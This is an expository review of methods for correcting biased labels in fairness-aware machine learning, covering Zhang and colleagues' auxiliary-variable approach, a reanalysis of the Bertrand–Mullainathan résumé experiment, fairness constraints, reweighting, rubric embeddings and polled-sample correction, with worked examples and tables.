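Some consequences of the assumptions can be checked in the records. The advantaged group's approval rate must be at least as high as the disadvantaged group's at every level of Z and X. Z must also change both groups' approval rates in the same direction. If any of these conditions fails, at least one assumption is false.

Passing proves much less. The savings-account table obeys all three rules, but it would look the same if the bank had made no mistakes and the advantaged applicants deserved more loans, at rates of 0.37 and 0.64 against 0.225 and 0.45. The rules that errors are one-way and unaffected by Z would still hold, since there would be no errors. Only the assumption that the groups are equally deserving rules this out, and that assumption concerns decisions nobody has observed. Splitting the records by Z therefore determines how much discrimination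 and favouritism there was if the groups are equally deserving, but not whether they are.

Zhang and colleagues let the user replace equal desert with a chosen difference, κ, which is the advantaged group's fair rate minus the disadvantaged group's. They introduce it mainly for institutions that deliberately support a disadvantaged group, as some diversity programmes do. Suppose the bank decides that disadvantaged applicants should have a fair rate five percentage points higher than comparable advantaged applicants, so κ = −0.05. The fair rates calculated from the same table become 0.315 and 0.63 for the disadvantaged group and 0.265 and 0.58 for the advantaged group. The estimated share of deserving disadvantaged applicants who were refused rises from 25% to 29%, although no decision has changed. The bank has to choose κ itself because the records are consistent with both values.

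The other assumptions have their own sensitivity formulas. Suppose undeserved approvals in the disadvantaged group, which should never happen, occur with probability δ₀, and undeserved refusals in the advantaged group with probability δ₁. When both are small, the calculated fair rate is too high by about

δ₀(1 − τ)/(1 − α) − δ₁τ/(1 − β)

If the bank approves 5% of undeserving disadvantaged applicants, the formula gives 0.347 instead of 0.3 for people without savings accounts. If the bank also wrongly refuses 5% of deserving advantaged applicants, the two errors partly cancel and the result falls to about 0.33. Someone who knows both probabilities can remove the error completely with an exact version of the formula. Usually nobody knows them, so in practice the exact version is used to try several values and see whether the conclusion still holds.

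The condition that Z must not affect the errors works the same way. If the bank refuses 25% of deserving disadvantaged applicants without a savings account but 30% of those with one, the calculated fair rates become 0.33 and 0.62, still close to the truth. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their formulas that the method is robust to mild violations. That is reasonable for this example, in which Z doubles the fair rate. The method is much more fragile when Z has only a weak effect on the fair rate, because the calculation then relies on comparing two small differences.

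### How well the method predicts

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants, for whom they knew the desert decision. The bias was heavy. Depending on two background characteristics, 25% to 73% of deserving disadvantaged applicants were refused, and 22% to 73% of undeserving advantaged ones were accepted. They compared five models, running 1,000 simulations for each setting with 2,000 or 4,000 applicants per simulation.

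The table gives the results with 4,000 applicants. Each figure is the chance that the model ranks a random person with a yes above a random person with a no, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the middle column, the one-way assumption is false, and each of the two errors it rules out happens 10% of the time.

| Model | Fair decisions, assumptions true | Fair decisions, one-way errors false | Observed decisions, assumptions true |
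|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.606 |
| Ordinary prediction of the record | 0.603 | 0.612 | 0.772 |
| The same without the sensitive attribute | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.628 |
| The same with the attribute's effect forced to zero | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.628 |
| Reweighted records | 0.795 | 0.779 | 0.676 |

(The 0.772 stands under the wrong abbreviation in the published table, which lists the constrained model twice. The text makes clear that it belongs to ordinary prediction.)

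The models rank in almost the opposite order on fair decisions as on recorded ones. A bank that chose its model by testing on held-out records would pick the one that is worst at finding deserving applicants. The new method's margin over the alternatives deserves less weight, because the simulation was built to satisfy that method's assumptions and reweighting still came within 0.025 of it.

The simulations also checked the confidence intervals for θ, the share of decisions that differ from the deserved one. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

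| Probability of each forbidden error | 2,000 applicants | 4,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| 10% | 85.1% | 83.6% |

When the one-way assumption is false, doubling the data makes the intervals less reliable. They shrink around a value that is slightly wrong.

Real files contain many more than two characteristics, which makes the method's error shrink more slowly as records are added. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated fair rates shrinks like n^(−p/(2p + d)), where n is the number of records, d is the number of characteristics and p measures how smoothly the rates vary with them. With p = 2, quadrupling the number of records cuts the error by 37% with two characteristics but only 16% with twelve.

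### A second look at 4,870 résumés

For a test on real data, Zhang and colleagues used the experiment in Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They took real résumés from job websites, changed the schools and employers, and sorted them into higher and lower quality. To widen the difference, they added things like volunteering, honours or extra computer skills to the better ones. Most employers received four résumés, two of each quality. In each pair, one résumé had a name common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. The researchers then counted the invitations to interview.

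The names were assigned at random, so résumés with White-sounding and Black-sounding names were equally good on average. Those with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45% of the time. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight more years of experience.

The assumption that the two groups are equally deserving is far more believable in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment than in a bank's files. The experiment assigned names at random, so a résumé deserved the same response under either name. In ordinary records, they observe, people who look alike to a researcher may look different to an employer, who sees more.

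Zhang and colleagues used the quality label as Z, and years of experience, number of previous jobs and ten other characteristics as X. They estimated that 1.6% of the decisions were unfair, with a 95% interval from 0.85% to 2.4%. This is the same finding as the 3.2-point gap in callback rates, expressed as a share of all decisions. Under the one-way assumption, every unfair decision either lowers the Black callback rate below the fair rate or raises the White one above it. The gap is the sum of these two effects, wherever the fair rate lies. Since each set of names appears on half the résumés, the share of unfair decisions among all résumés is half the gap. Half of 3.2 is 1.6, and halving the gap's interval (1.68 to 4.73 points) gives 0.84 to 2.37. The estimate can therefore be calculated without the quality label, so it provides no evidence that the label works as an auxiliary variable.

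The label does matter for two other results: how the unfairness divides between discrimination and favouritism, and which résumés deserved a callback. The estimated favouritism towards White-sounding names was close to zero for almost every résumé. The estimated discrimination was also near zero for most, but it was around 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200 résumés, nearly all for jobs as sales representatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. But Bertrand and Mullainathan compared six occupations, including sales representatives, and couldn't reject the hypothesis that the racial gap was the same in all of them. The whole experiment produced only about 390 callbacks, so a flexible model with a dozen characteristics could easily find a cluster that wouldn't appear in another sample.

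On the second, Zhang and colleagues let each model choose as many résumés for a callback as the employers had. Of the résumés with Black-sounding names that the new method chose, ordinary prediction rejected 65%, ordinary prediction without the name rejected 34%, and the other two methods rejected 51%. Nobody knows which résumés deserved a callback, so the comparison can't show which model is right.

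### Is résumé quality a sound auxiliary variable?

The callback rates by quality, from Bertrand and Mullainathan, are the four numbers that the formula needs.

| Names | Lower quality | Higher quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | 8.50% | 10.79% | 2.29 points |
| Black-sounding | 6.19% | 6.70% | 0.51 points |

The callback rates pass all three checks. White-sounding names get more callbacks at both levels of résumé quality, and better résumés get more callbacks under both sets of names. But the formula turns these rates into fair callback rates of 23% and 25%, more than double the rates for White-sounding names. That can't be right under the one-way assumption, under which every deserving applicant with a White-sounding name gets a call. The calculation also gives a negative β, which is impossible because β is a probability.

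Chance could explain this. The difference of 0.51 points for Black-sounding names has a standard error of about one point. If the true difference were 1.5 points, the formula would give fair rates equal to the White callback rates, no favouritism, and refusal of a third of the deserving applicants with Black-sounding names. These pooled figures also leave out the other characteristics, which Zhang and colleagues include. Their estimator considers only values between 0 and 1, which is sensible but hides the warning that an impossible probability would have given. If the data were best fitted by a β below zero, one would expect such a method to estimate almost no favouritism.

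Zhang and colleagues argue that because employers never saw the quality label, it can't have influenced how unfairly they behaved, once the other characteristics are taken into account. But employers did see what the label stood for. For example, 92% of the higher-quality résumés had an e-mail address and only 3% of the lower-quality ones did, and Zhang and colleagues don't list e-mail addresses among the characteristics in X. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's analysis, an e-mail address raised the callback rate by about three percentage points for White-sounding names and not at all for Black-sounding ones. Employers could react to quality differently depending on the name unless it left no visible trace beyond X, in which case it could hardly help to predict what a résumé deserves.

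Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that something like that happened, with employers paying less attention to the details of résumés with Black-sounding names, or giving them less credit. In that case, discrimination grows with quality. If there was no favouritism, employers refused 27% of the deserving applicants with Black-sounding names and lower-quality résumés, and 38% of those with higher-quality ones. Putting that eleven-point difference into the sensitivity formula lowers the estimated fair rates from 23% and 25% to 8.5% and 10.8%. Because quality changes callbacks so little in this experiment, the method lacks the robustness it had in the savings-account example.

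Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) had already explained the same weak response differently. It supposes that an employer calls an applicant when their visible qualifications, plus a guess about the hidden ones, minus any racial penalty, exceed a threshold. If hidden qualifications vary more in one group, visible ones have less effect on who gets called in that group. Neumark assumes that a given qualification adds equally to the perceived productivity of Black and White applicants, so the weaker response for Black-sounding names measures how much more Black applicants' hidden qualifications vary.

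Neumark estimates that the spread was 15% to 37% wider for Black-sounding names, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Because callbacks are rare, the bar for getting one is high, and a wider spread puts more applicants above it. This would have masked part of the penalty. After removing this effect, Neumark estimates that the penalty lowers the callback rate by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 3.0 points in a standard analysis.

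Neumark's assumption can be partly tested, because the experiment varied several qualifications. If only the spread differs between the groups, every qualification should lose the same proportion of its effect under a Black-sounding name. The data didn't reject this, but they are too noisy to rule out other explanations. In one set of Neumark's simulations, wrongly assuming equal effects distorted the size of the estimated discrimination but not its direction, and it didn't lead to an estimate of discrimination where there was none.

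In Zhang and colleagues' model, the weak response comes from frequent refusals, and in Neumark's it comes from uncertainty about hidden qualities. Bertrand and Mullainathan explain it by inattention. All three accounts include discrimination by employers, which the random assignment of names is enough to establish. They differ on how many applicants deserved a call and which ones, and the callback records aren't enough to determine either.

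## Can reweighting, fairness rules or better inputs do the job instead?

Most software for fair prediction keeps the recorded decision as the target and adds a rule that the model must satisfy while fitting the records. It doesn't try to work out what anyone deserved. One common rule, demographic parity, requires the model to approve the same share of each group. Another, equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, which means the model must approve the same share of the people in each group who have a yes on record. An institution can check both rules using only its own records, but this also means a model can pass while refusing people who deserve a yes.

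### A rule that holds only on the records

A bank receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 60 applicants deserve a loan: 40 employees and 20 self-employed people. The bank approved all 60 in group A, but in group B it approved the employees and refused the self-employed. It then trains a model that reproduces these decisions exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
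| Applicants who deserve a loan | 60 | 60 |
| Approvals on record | 60 | 40 |
| Approvals by the model | 60 | 40 |
| Share of recorded approvals that the model approves | 100% | 100% |
| Share of deserving applicants that the model approves | 100% | 67% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity perfectly on the recorded decisions and fails badly on the fair ones.

Requiring equal approval rates would help a little. If the model must approve 50 people from each group, it can take 50 of the 60 recorded approvals in group A. In group B it takes the 40 employees and needs ten more, but the records show everyone left as rejected. If it learns about group B only from group B's records, it can't distinguish the 20 self-employed people who deserved a loan from the 40 applicants who didn't. Ten picked at random would include three or four who deserved one. The approval rates are now equal, but 83%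 of the deserving applicants in group A get a loan, compared with about 72% in group B.

### When a fairness rule finds the right answer

Fairness rules do better when the bias affects people at random within a group. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study records in which the advantaged group's labels are accurate, but some people in the disadvantaged group who deserve a yes are recorded as a no, and others are missing from the records.

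Suppose each group has 400 applicants, 100 of whom deserve a yes, and the files clearly show which ones. In the disadvantaged group, 60 of the 100 deserving applicants have a no on record, and 200 of the 300 undeserving applicants are missing from the records. That leaves 40 correct yeses, 60 wrong noes and 100 correct noes. The table shows how often three possible rules disagree with the records.

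| Rule | Disagreements, disadvantaged group | Disagreements, advantaged group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the deserving applicants | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reject the whole disadvantaged group, judge the other group correctly | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Reject everyone | 40 | 100 | 140 |

Ordinary training picks the second rule, which rejects the whole disadvantaged group, because it fits the records best. Equal opportunity excludes that rule because it approves everyone with a recorded yes in the advantaged group and no one with a recorded yes in the disadvantaged group. To reject the whole disadvantaged group under this constraint, the model would have to reject everybody, which fits the advantaged group's accurate records very badly. Among the rules that equal opportunity allows, the correct one fits the records best.

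The correct rule is still available because the bias affected deserving applicants at random. The 40 with a recorded yes are a representative sample of the 100 who deserved one, so a rule that treats the groups equally on recorded yeses also treats them equally on deserved yeses. The bank's bias instead removed every self-employed person from group B's approvals, so the remaining approvals couldn't be used to check how the model treated the self-employed.

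A simple form of reweighting fails in the 400-applicant case. It gives more weight to the disadvantaged group's yeses until the group's ratio of yeses to noes matches the other group's. The records show 40 yeses and 160 noes for the disadvantaged group, and 100 yeses and 300 noes for the other, so each of the 40 yeses counts as one and a third. Together they count as about 53, which is still fewer than the 60 wrong noes on similar files. The correction is too small because so many of the group's undeserving applicants are missing from the records that its approval rate looks close to the other group's.

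Blum and Stangl compare three remedies. The strictest, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates, so the model must approve the same share of cases recorded as "no" in each group.

| Remedy | Deserving people missing | Deserved yeses changed to noes | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under a condition | Recovers, under two conditions |
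| Equalised odds | Recovers, under the same condition | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalised odds fails when biased decisions have changed the labels, because it requires both groups to have the same approval rate among applicants recorded as rejected. The correct rule violates this requirement in the 400-applicant case, where it approves 60 of the 160 such applicants in the disadvantaged group and none of the 300 in the other.

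Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, fails when people are missing from the records. In this example, the correct rule then approves half of the disadvantaged applicants on record and a quarter of the others. When nobody is missing, the correct rule approves a quarter of both groups, which is consistent with demographic parity. Blum and Stangl leave demographic parity out of their comparison as inadequate, which is too harsh for such complete records. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) later derived conditions under which it also succeeds, in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*

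In general, files don't show perfectly who deserves a yes. Let e be the error rate of the best possible rule, r the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and v the share of its deserved yeses that the bias changes to noes. Let k₁ and k₀ be the shares of its deserving and undeserving members who remain in the records. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2v)k₁ − ek₀] > 0

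(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₀ − e(1 − 2v)k₁] > 0

The first condition keeps "reject everyone" from fitting the records better than the best rule does, and the second does the same for "approve everyone". Both conditions hold for any level of bias except total bias if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best rule errs less than a quarter of the time. A large advantaged group helps because its accurate records help determine the rule used for everyone.

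These conditions come on top of demanding assumptions. The data must be unlimited, and the best rule must approve the same share of both groups and make errors at the same rate in both, with the errors spread evenly over the applicants. Blum and Stangl concede that equal rates of merit may not be realistic everywhere, but point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates.

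Sharma and Deshpande give a clearer picture of why the method works. If τ is the fair chance of a yes for disadvantaged people with a given file, the chance in the records is

(1 − v)τ / [τ + (k₀/k₁)(1 − τ)]

This always rises with τ, so the bias lowers people's chances but never changes their order within the group. The right people are still at the top of the list, so the fairness rule only has to set the correct cut-off. In the bank's records, however, deserving self-employed people in group B rank the same as people who deserve nothing, and no cut-off can separate them.

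Sharma and Deshpande also relax the assumption that errors are evenly spread. They let the error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit. In another version, they let the model decline to decide uncertain cases. That version can work for any population, on the cases that the best such model would decide, as long as that model satisfies equal opportunity on the fair labels.

Their paper also considers repeated bias, which can make the method fail even when a single round would not. With clear files and nobody missing, the first condition reduces to 1 − 2rv > 0. If two thirds of applicants are disadvantaged (r) and the bias changes 60% of their deserved yeses to noes (v), the left side is 0.2 and the method works. A second round that changes 60% of the remaining yeses brings the total to 84% and the left side to −0.12. The model that fits the records best under the rule then rejects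 everyone.

### Reweighting with a theory of the bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from an explicit account of how the bias arose. They imagine a judge who tries to be accurate but has a bias of a certain size. Among all the ways of labelling people that show that much bias, the recorded labels are the ones closest to the fair labels. If q\*(x) is the fair chance of a yes for someone with file x, the recorded chance q(x) is the one that minimises the average of

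D(q(x) ‖ q\*(x))

while the total violation of the fairness rule equals some amount ε. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The fair labels must satisfy the chosen rule exactly, so ε would be zero without bias.

With equal approval rates as the rule, the minimisation has a simple solution:

q(x) / [1 − q(x)] = m × q\*(x) / [1 − q\*(x)]

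The bias multiplies the odds of a yes by a constant m, the same for every member of a group. Giving that group's yeses 1/m times the weight of its noes undoes this. Nobody knows m, so Jiang and Nachum train a model, measure how far it is from satisfying the fairness rule, adjust the weights and train again. They prove that with the right weights, training on the recorded labels is equivalent to training on the fair ones, although with a somewhat different mix of people. They prefer reweighting to changing the labels, which a court might regard as falsifying data.

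The assumption about m is stronger than it looks. Suppose a disadvantaged group has equal numbers of strong applicants, whose fair chance is 80%, and weaker ones, whose fair chance is 50%. The bias might halve everyone's odds, or the bank might refuse a quarter of those who deserve a loan, as in Blum and Stangl's model. In both cases, the weights bring the group's average back to the correct 65%.

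| | Strong applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Fair chance | 80% | 50% |
| Recorded chance if the bias halves the odds | 67% | 33% |
| After reweighting | 80% | 50% |
| Recorded chance if the bank refuses a quarter of the deserving | 60% | 37.5% |
| After reweighting | 75% | 55% |

In the second version, the average is right but both estimates are wrong by five points. An analyst who sees only the records can't tell which version applies. The 65% target is also an assumption. It comes from the rule that the groups should have equal approval rates, and a different rule would generally give different weights and different "fair" labels.

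Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five benchmark datasets, each with four fairness rules. In most of the twenty comparisons, it violated the rule less than the other methods did. It also raised the error rate in all twenty, by 0.07 to 18 percentage points. But those errors are disagreements with the recorded labels, so some may be corrections.

Only one of their experiments had known true labels. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits and relabelled a random fifth of the training images as 2. A model trained on these labels got 88.2% of the test digits right. Their method got 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels, and the best alternative got 94.1%. The result is encouraging because random relabelling isn't the kind of bias their theory assumes. In the theory, bias multiplies the odds of a label by a constant, so an image that is certainly a 7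 could never be labelled 2. But the researchers supplied the share of digits that should be 2s, a tenth, and a bank rarely knows the corresponding figure for its applicants.

### Writing the bias down

An analyst who knows how the bias works can put that knowledge straight into the model. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, do this with a short program attached to a neural network. The network estimates the fair chance of a yes, h(x), which nobody observes. The program turns it into a prediction for the record:

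P(recorded yes) = h(x)(1 − p₋) + [1 − h(x)]p₊

where p₋ is the chance that a deserved yes becomes a no and p₊ the chance of the reverse. Both can differ between groups. Training adjusts the network until the predicted records match the real ones, and the analyst then discards the program and keeps h. If a quarter of deserving applicants are refused and there are no undeserved approvals, recorded chances of 60% and 37.5% lead back to 80% and 50%, the answer that reweighting missed.

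This approach doesn't require the groups to be equally deserving. In simulations where merit differed between groups, Adriaensen and colleagues' method removed only the part of the gap that came from bias, while the fairness rules they compared it with removed the whole gap.

However, p₋ and p₊ must come from elsewhere, because if the program has to learn them together with the network, the fair chances are no longer identified. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore use background knowledge or a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels. A rough estimate may be good enough. In a simulation where the true rate of bias was 0.3, small errors in the assumed rate did little harm.

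The researchers also tested the method on data from 856 students, which included both an unbiased label, whether the student passed an exam, and a biased one, human annotators' guesses. Earlier researchers had primed the annotators in a way that biased them against male students. When given the bias rates, the method predicted exam results better than the other remedies did, though not as well as a model trained on the results themselves. When the researchers scored every method against the annotators' guesses instead, the other remedies appeared to be better. A version of the program with simpler assumptions did better than the full one, perhaps because only 149 students failed, too few to estimate some of the rates well.

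### Why more information can make predictions worse

All these remedies change how a model learns from the labels. Analysts can instead change which information about people the model uses. They usually give it every input they have, assuming that useless ones won't affect the scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can make the scores worse when the labels are biased.

Let X be the inputs already in the model and Z an extra one. Both models predict the recorded outcome Y, but we care about their errors on the fair outcome Y\*. Adding Z changes the average squared error on Y\* by

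V − 2C

V measures how much the extra input, Z, moves people's scores. It is the average variance that Z adds to the predictions among people with the same X. C is the average covariance between those movements and Y\*. The extra input does harm when C is less than half of V, that is, when it moves scores a lot without bringing them closer to the truth.

The invented firm marks down the quarter of applicants over fifty by eight points. If age has nothing to do with merit once the rest of the file is known, adding age to files that contain no other hint of it gives V = 8² × ¼ × ¾ = 12 and C = 0, so the squared error rises by 12. Calculating the errors directly gives the same result. With age, the model is eight points wrong for a quarter of applicants, an average squared error of 16, while without age it is two points wrong for everyone, an average of 4. Even if older applicants did merit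 less than younger ones with similar files, leaving age out would still give more accurate scores, as long as the real difference was smaller than the eight-point mark-down.

An input can also move a score in the wrong direction. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one in the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend again. That person is still more likely to be arrested again, because more police are nearby. A model that predicts arrests will therefore raise that person's score because of the neighbourhood, when it should lower the score. C is then negative, and the model would work better without the neighbourhood as an input.

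Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. They knew who was arrested again but not who offended again, so they simulated offending under different assumptions. A model without the neighbourhood predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but including the neighbourhood improved predictions when they assumed a strong enough tendency the other way. They can't determine from the arrest data which assumption is true.

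The researchers got something closer to a true outcome from health records, using a synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study. They trained two models to predict the next year's spending, one with 150 inputs and the other with the 128 that remained after they removed past spending and demographic information. They then counted how many of each model's top-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with 128 inputs found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

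Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the errors in the labels are independent noise, extra inputs never make predictions of the true outcome worse, given enough data. Biased inputs don't contradict the result either. Zink and colleagues' cancer model improved when they added race, but its label was an actual diagnosis, and the bias was in the family histories. Because C depends on Y\*, the records alone can't show which inputs to remove. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true outcomes for a subset of people, or trying a range of plausible assumptions.

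### A rubric in place of the full application

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) offer a way to choose inputs when the file is mostly text. They ask the experts who make the decisions which factors should count, and give the model only those.

Isley and colleagues used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 round. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth so that they had something to measure against, although the officers may have had biases of their own. They then added a known bias by raising each man's score by a random amount with average b and standard deviation 1, and lowering each woman's by an amount drawn in the same way. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, which shifted the average gap between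 men and women by up to five points in men's favour.

The models never saw the applicants' recorded gender. They saw text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a document. To measure a trained model's bias, the researchers used another language model to rewrite each application in a male and a female version, with different names, pronouns and other cues. The bias is the average difference between the two predicted scores. If the added bias depends only on gender, a model that predicts the biased scores perfectly from its inputs will have a bias of

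B₀ + 2bG

B₀ is the bias the model would have if it learned from the true scores. G is the average difference between the two versions in the probability that the applicant is male, given the model's inputs. G is zero when nothing about gender can be inferred from the inputs, and the model then picks up none of the added bias, but it picks up all of it when gender can be inferred completely and G is close to one.

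For the embeddings, G was 0.91, and a model could tell a random man's application from a random woman's 99.6% of the time. B₀ was about −0.64, a slight bias against men, so at b = 2.5 the formula gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or 3.9 points in favour of men. The measured bias followed the formula closely. When the researchers admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women fell almost to zero, and the average true score of the admitted class fell too.

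They compared several remedies:

- Redaction replaces names, pronouns and similar cues with neutral ones. A model could still tell men's applications from women's 81.3% of the time, using subtler patterns in the text. Rewriting the cues can't change a redacted application, so these models pass the test for bias by construction, but they can still reproduce the bias in the labels.
- Orthogonalisation adjusts the embeddings so that none of their numbers correlates with gender. Moderate bias remained, and the admitted class was weaker. The method pushes admissions towards equal rates even if one group is better qualified.
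- Marginalisation averages the predictions for the male and female versions. It also passes the test by construction, but it admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric did. With unbiased scores the embedding model slightly favoured women, probably because gender stood in for qualifications that the embeddings had missed, and averaging took that advantage away.

The researchers worked with admissions staff to build a rubric of 396 measures: 335 from transcripts, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model then scored every application on each measure. A model could tell men from women from these scores only 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Models that used the rubric showed almost no bias at any value of b. The classes they admitted were the most gender-balanced of any method and had the highest true scores.

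Compared with a model that used the rubric alone, a model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores better but the true scores worse, as expected from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result. If officers score applicants on the factors in the rubric and little else, the embeddings add almost no information about the true score (C is near zero) but a good deal about gender.

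The comparison favours the rubric. Its designers started from the officers' own scoring guide and added features when early versions of the model disagreed with the officers, whose scores then served as the truth. The rubric model admitted the best class even at b = 0, so bias doesn't explain all of its lead. Isley and colleagues also ran a more independent test on students who enrolled in 2024, using first-year grades in quantitative courses as the true outcome and adding a bias to them. The rubric again picked students with higher real grades than the embeddings did. But these students had all been admitted already, so the test can't show how the method would rank the full pool of applicants.

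Isley and colleagues list other limits. A rubric takes a lot of expert time and leaves out group membership even where that would be useful, as in some medical predictions. They tried it at only one programme and used one family of language models to score the applications. A few rubric scores changed detectably when they altered the gender cues.

The most serious limit is that biased labels can distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate criterion. Isley and colleagues use public service as an example. Suppose applicants with public service deserve 13 points and those without it deserve 10. Half the applicants are women, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men have done public service. Reviewers take two points off every woman's score. Four in five applicants with public service are women, so that group's average recorded score is 11.4. One in five of the rest are women, so their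 average is 9.6. A model whose only input is public service would therefore value it at 1.8 points instead of 3. The model would pass any test that changes names and pronouns, but it would underrate everyone who had done public service, including the men.

Isley and colleagues tested this danger by adding a bias in favour of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric includes an applicant's main subject. The rubric models still showed almost no bias when the researchers changed the gender cues, and they admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the added bias grew, the true scores of the classes the rubric models admitted fell, eventually below those of the classes the embedding models admitted.

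## How does a small polled sample correct everyone's score?

Every remedy so far needs something that the records don't contain, such as the rate of bias, the right share of approvals or an expert's rubric. The method of Brotto and colleagues needs the fair scores of a few people. Their example is an insurer whose model gives too many high risk scores in a small city. Interviewers collect details such as age, profession and driving history from a few residents, and specialists use these to work out the risk score each resident should have had. Brotto and colleagues compare this to a poll. The remaining problem is to work out everyone else's fair score.

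Researchers call this weak supervision, because only a few cases have correct labels and the information about the rest is incomplete. The term can also mean using a program to guess a label for every case by combining many easily obtained but unreliable sources. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) shows that labels guessed this way can be arbitrarily unfair even when the true labels would have allowed a fair model. The labels in a polled sample are supposed to be correct, but there are very few of them.

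### When the bias is a straight line

The simplest test case in the paper has 1,000 simulated people who differ in one characteristic, x, spaced evenly from −3 to 3. It could be wealth, measured from the average. The fair score is x². The bias averages 2x, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 comes on top, so the average score on record is

x² + 2x

People at x = 1 and x = −1 both merit a score of 1, but on average the first group gets 3 and the second gets −1. The bias also reverses some rankings. People at x = 2 merit 4 and get 8, while people at x = −3 merit 9 and get 3.

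Suppose an analyst knows that the average bias follows a straight line, a + bx, but not which one. A panel polls one person at x = 1 and another at x = −1 and finds that both deserve 1. Leaving the noise aside, the record is 2 points too high for the first and 2 points too low for the second, so

a + b = 2

a − b = −2

and the only solution is a = 0 and b = 2. The analyst can now subtract 2x from all 1,000 records, although the panel examined only two people.

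With noise, two people aren't enough to estimate the slope accurately. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.7, which moves the corrected scores at either end of the range by about two points. Polling fifty people at each of the two places reduces the typical error in the slope to 0.1.

Polling more people at x = 1 and x = −1 would not show whether the bias is a straight line. A bias of 2x³ matches the line 2x at both points, but at x = 3 it is 54 instead of 6.

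### A correction of unknown shape

Brotto and colleagues don't assume the bias has a particular shape. They first smooth the records by replacing each person's score with the average over ten neighbouring people. This reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.3 but leaves the bias, so the smoothed score at x = 1 is still about 3.

A neural network then turns the smoothed scores into corrected ones. It has three layers, each of which adds up its inputs after multiplying them by adjustable weights. Between layers, the network replaces negative results with zero, which allows it to produce curves as well as straight lines. Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

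Σ (Y\*ᵢ − Ŷᵢ)² + λW₁

Ŷᵢ is the corrected score of person i. The sum covers only the polled people, whose fair scores Y\*ᵢ are known. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of corrected and fair scores across the whole population, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the scores in one distribution to turn it into the other.

For two lists of the same length, W₁ is the average gap between scores of the same rank, so the order in which people appear in either list makes no difference. If the fair scores are 50, 60 and 70 and the corrected scores are 80, 55 and 60, the sorted lists differ by 5, 0 and 10, and W₁ is 5.

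The number λ sets how much the distance counts. At λ = 0, only errors on the polled people count, so the network can give everyone else any score. With a large λ, the network's scores have a better overall distribution but can have larger errors on the polled people. The right value depends on the units. Moving from a 10-point scale to a 100-point scale multiplies the squared errors by 100 but the distance by only 10, so λ has to be ten times larger to keep the same balance.

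Most fairness rules compare groups, so someone has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. This method compares everyone's scores with a list of fair scores, so it can handle age or wealth without dividing people into old and young or rich and poor.

### The right scores for the wrong people

Suppose the 58-year-old woman and two younger people apply to the invented firm, which interviews anyone who scores at least 65. The firm has learned that the three fair scores are 50, 64 and 70, but not which applicant each score belongs to. It ranks the applicants by their recorded scores and assigns the fair scores in the same order, so the person with the highest recorded score gets 70.

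| Applicant | Fair score | Score on record | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 58 | 70 | 62 | 64 |
| First younger applicant | 64 | 64 | 70 |
| Second younger applicant | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The corrected list contains the right numbers, so its Wasserstein distance from the fair scores is zero. But the woman still doesn't get an interview, and a younger applicant whose fair score falls just short of the threshold gets one. Brotto and colleagues call this the permutation problem. There are six ways to assign three scores to three people, and the distance is zero for all of them. Polling the woman rules out four, and polling a second applicant leaves only the correct one.

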